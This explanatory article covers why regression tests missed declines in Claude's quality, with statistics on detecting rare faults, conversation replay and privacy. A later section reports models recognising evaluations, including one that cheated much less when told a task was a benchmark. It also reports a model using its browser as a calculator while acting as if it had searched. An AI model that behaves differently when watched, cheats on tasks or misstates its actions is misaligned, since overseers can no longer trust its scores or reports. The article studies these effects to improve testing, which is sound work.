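- **Wrong servers:** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread its load made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
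- **Stray characters:** From 25 August, a configuration error on one type of chip sometimes gave a high probability to words that hardly ever fit. An English reply could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.
- **Missing words:** A change to the code that chooses each next word exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The most probable word sometimes dropped out of consideration. An earlier workaround had masked the fault, and engineers had removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

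Anthropic's usual checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, hands-on spot checks and a canary release. The company says its evaluations did not capture the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A benchmark that scores only the finished work does not register a mistake the model has repaired, although a user may notice the extra steps. If a fault causes a mistake in 10% of tasks and the model repairs four out of five of those mistakes, the pass rate falls by two points instead of ten, and detecting the fall takes about 25 times as many tasks.

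### How a rare fault disappears in an average

The wrong-server fault was hard to detect mainly because it affected so few requests. If two versions answer different questions, the formula for comparing two rates, already used for heart reactions, gives the number of questions needed. At the usual 5% significance level and 90% power, detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 3,900 questions per version. Anthropic did not publish how much the fault lowered the quality of the affected answers, so the table uses an assumed drop of 20 points. A 20-point drop on 0.8% of requests lowers the average by only 0.16 points.

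The paired columns are based on the assumption that the fault only turns right answers into wrong ones, and that other results flip in both directions even without it. In Amazon's harmless reruns at temperature zero, about 2% of results typically flipped. At the higher temperature used to find stable questions, about 20% did.

| Decline | Shift in the average | Unpaired, questions per version | Paired, 2% flip anyway | Paired, 20% flip anyway |
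|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points on all requests | 3 points | 3,900 | 570 | 2,700 |
| 20 points on 16% of requests | 3.2 points | 3,500 | 520 | 2,400 |
| 20 points on 0.8% of requests | 0.16 points | 1.3 million | 89,000 | 830,000 |
| 20 points, all questions sent to the faulty servers | 20 points | 110 | 47 | 95 |

Pairing greatly reduces the number of questions needed when answers hardly vary between runs, but detecting the rare fault still requires 89,000. Sending the questions directly to each type of server reduces this to about a hundred or fewer. Without pairing, each tenfold drop in the share of affected requests multiplies the number of questions needed by about a hundred, so testing each server type separately helps far more than enlarging the benchmark.

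Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. This would help most if the company scored each server type separately, because an average over all servers would again dilute the fault's effect on the score.

A test for one symptom can be even cheaper. Suppose the fault puts Thai characters into one in a thousand English answers, and a healthy system almost never produces them. A program that searches for these characters has a 90% chance of finding at least one case in 2,300 answers. Anthropic has added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

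A fault that affects few requests can still reach many people. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to a wrong server. At a constant, independent 0.8% chance per request, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one such error after 45 requests. The actual rate rose, and later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a run of poor answers while others had none.

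At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Suppose 1% of normal answers and 5% of faulty ones draw a complaint. A fault in 0.8% of answers would then raise the complaint rate from 1% to 1.03%. With ten million answers a day, that increase would be well beyond sampling error, but a news story or a wave of new users could easily change the rate as much. A fault in 16% of answers would raise the rate to 1.64%. Complaints about Claude spiked on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

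### Three product changes in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces another series of complaints to three changes.

| Change | In force | What the checks showed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, medium instead of high | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| Caching fault that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | No fault |
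| Instruction limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | No decline in several weeks of testing |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that internal testing failed to catch any of the three issues. This is too harsh about reasoning effort, because Anthropic's tests had shown the loss of quality. The company misjudged how much users would mind it. A benchmark can measure a drop in quality and a gain in speed, but someone still has to decide whether the trade is worth it, and users' opinions are the best evidence for that.

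The caching fault was a failure of test coverage. Anthropic had meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The fault got through code reviews, several kinds of automated test and internal use, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. A benchmark that starts every task in a new session would never trigger this fault, however many questions it included. But a test that simulates an hour's pause and checks whether later reasoning is still there could have found it.

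The length limit was an instruction to keep final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions to see each line's effect, and ran a broader set of evaluations than it had before the release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit.

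Anthropic did not publish the number of questions or a margin of error. If the drop was three percentage points, a paired test of 500 questions in which 10% of the answers flipped would have detected it only a little more than half the time, so the original tests may have been too small. They may also have lacked tasks that the limit harmed. A similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, although trying many lines on many evaluations will produce some drops by chance. Withdrawing one instruction is easy, so Anthropic did not need strong evidence to act.

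As in 2025, the first reports looked like normal variation, and Anthropic's internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Each change affected different users at different times, which made the decline look random. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users helped it find the causes. It now plans broader evaluations for every change to these instructions, gradual releases, and more use of the public version by its staff.

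Users can also examine their own records. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the model had begun to edit sooner and research less. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her analysis. Still, developers could track such behaviour alongside pass rates, because a change may show up even when the model corrects its mistakes.

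### Privacy and the replay of real conversations

Anthropic limits when its engineers may see users' conversations, especially those that users have not reported. This protects users' privacy, but it made the 2025 investigation harder because it kept engineers from examples they needed to reproduce the faults. Users choose which conversations to report, so the reported conversations cannot show how common a fault is.

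OpenAI has tried to make regression tests more like real use without having staff read private chats. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) removed identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used a model grader to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

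When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Where the researchers could compare it with a standard set of difficult prompts, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the replay's forecasts were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed.

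The researchers made their largest error on a fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test system and the one serving users. Claude Code's caching fault had also been hard to reproduce because Anthropic's internal set-up differed from the public product.

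Privacy still restricts what a developer can replay. OpenAI included only users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, business accounts, its coding tool and API requests. It also left out conversations with attached files for technical reasons. A fault confined to any of these would not appear in the main results. A sample can also miss rare faults, since a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

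### Models that recognise a test

A regression test is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it does with users. In the OpenAI study, GPT-5.2 identified 98.9–100% of conversations from ordinary evaluations as tests, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, and the share for replayed conversations was much closer to this figure.

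The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before release. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between being able to recognise a test when asked and thinking about it unprompted. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee these systems are weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that in 96% of runs in one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

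A model can consider that it might be in an evaluation without behaving differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations, so recognizing an evaluation does not necessarily improve a model's score. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the score in opposite directions.

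An informal experiment shows how this could affect a comparison of versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task on which they tended to cheat, with or without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
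| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Apparent improvement | 23 points | 46 points |

The measured improvement doubles although the task is the same. The line also hints at what the test measures, which may explain why it had an effect when a bare announcement in OpenAI's study did not. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it shows that identical questions do not guarantee a fair paired comparison if the new version recognises the test more often or reacts to it differently.

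In Anthropic's own audit, signs of test recognition influenced a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), who cites these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the behaviour better or worse. Without that information, nobody can correct the scores. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

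Test recognition is probably a smaller problem for questions with a right answer, where a model has less reason to behave differently when tested. Anthropic does not mention it as a cause of either failure to detect a decline in Claude's quality.

### Benchmarks and human raters compared

| | Benchmark regression test | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Computing time, with almost free marking if a program can check the answer | About $0.75 per crowdworker judgment or $86 per expert judgment |
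| Repeatability | Four harmless reruns moved the average by at most 0.14 points | New raters often gave different scores and sometimes reversed a ranking |
| Sensitivity | 570 to 2,700 paired questions for a three-point drop | 6,600 votes for a 52% win rate |
| Coverage | Only faults that the questions trigger and the marking counts | Unforeseen faults too, but only in the answers that people read |

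The sensitivity figures measure different things, because a 52% win rate has no fixed equivalent in benchmark points. Benchmarks are clearly cheaper and more repeatable when answers are either right or wrong. Developers need people or a model grader to judge tone or helpfulness, since benchmarks can miss flaws such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

Paid raters would not necessarily have done better than the benchmark tests. If they had judged stored answers from a correctly working server, they would have missed all three faults of 2025. They would also have missed the caching fault unless someone had left a session idle for an hour. In a quick side-by-side comparison, they might even have preferred the shorter replies that the length limit produced.

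People are better than benchmarks at noticing faults that nobody thought to test for. A rater can report a Thai word in an English reply, while a benchmark may count the answer as correct. But if only one answer in a thousand contains such a word, raters would have to read about 2,300 answers for a 90% chance of finding one, which would take 115 hours at three minutes each. Once the fault is known, a program can search the same answers in seconds and repeat the search before every release.
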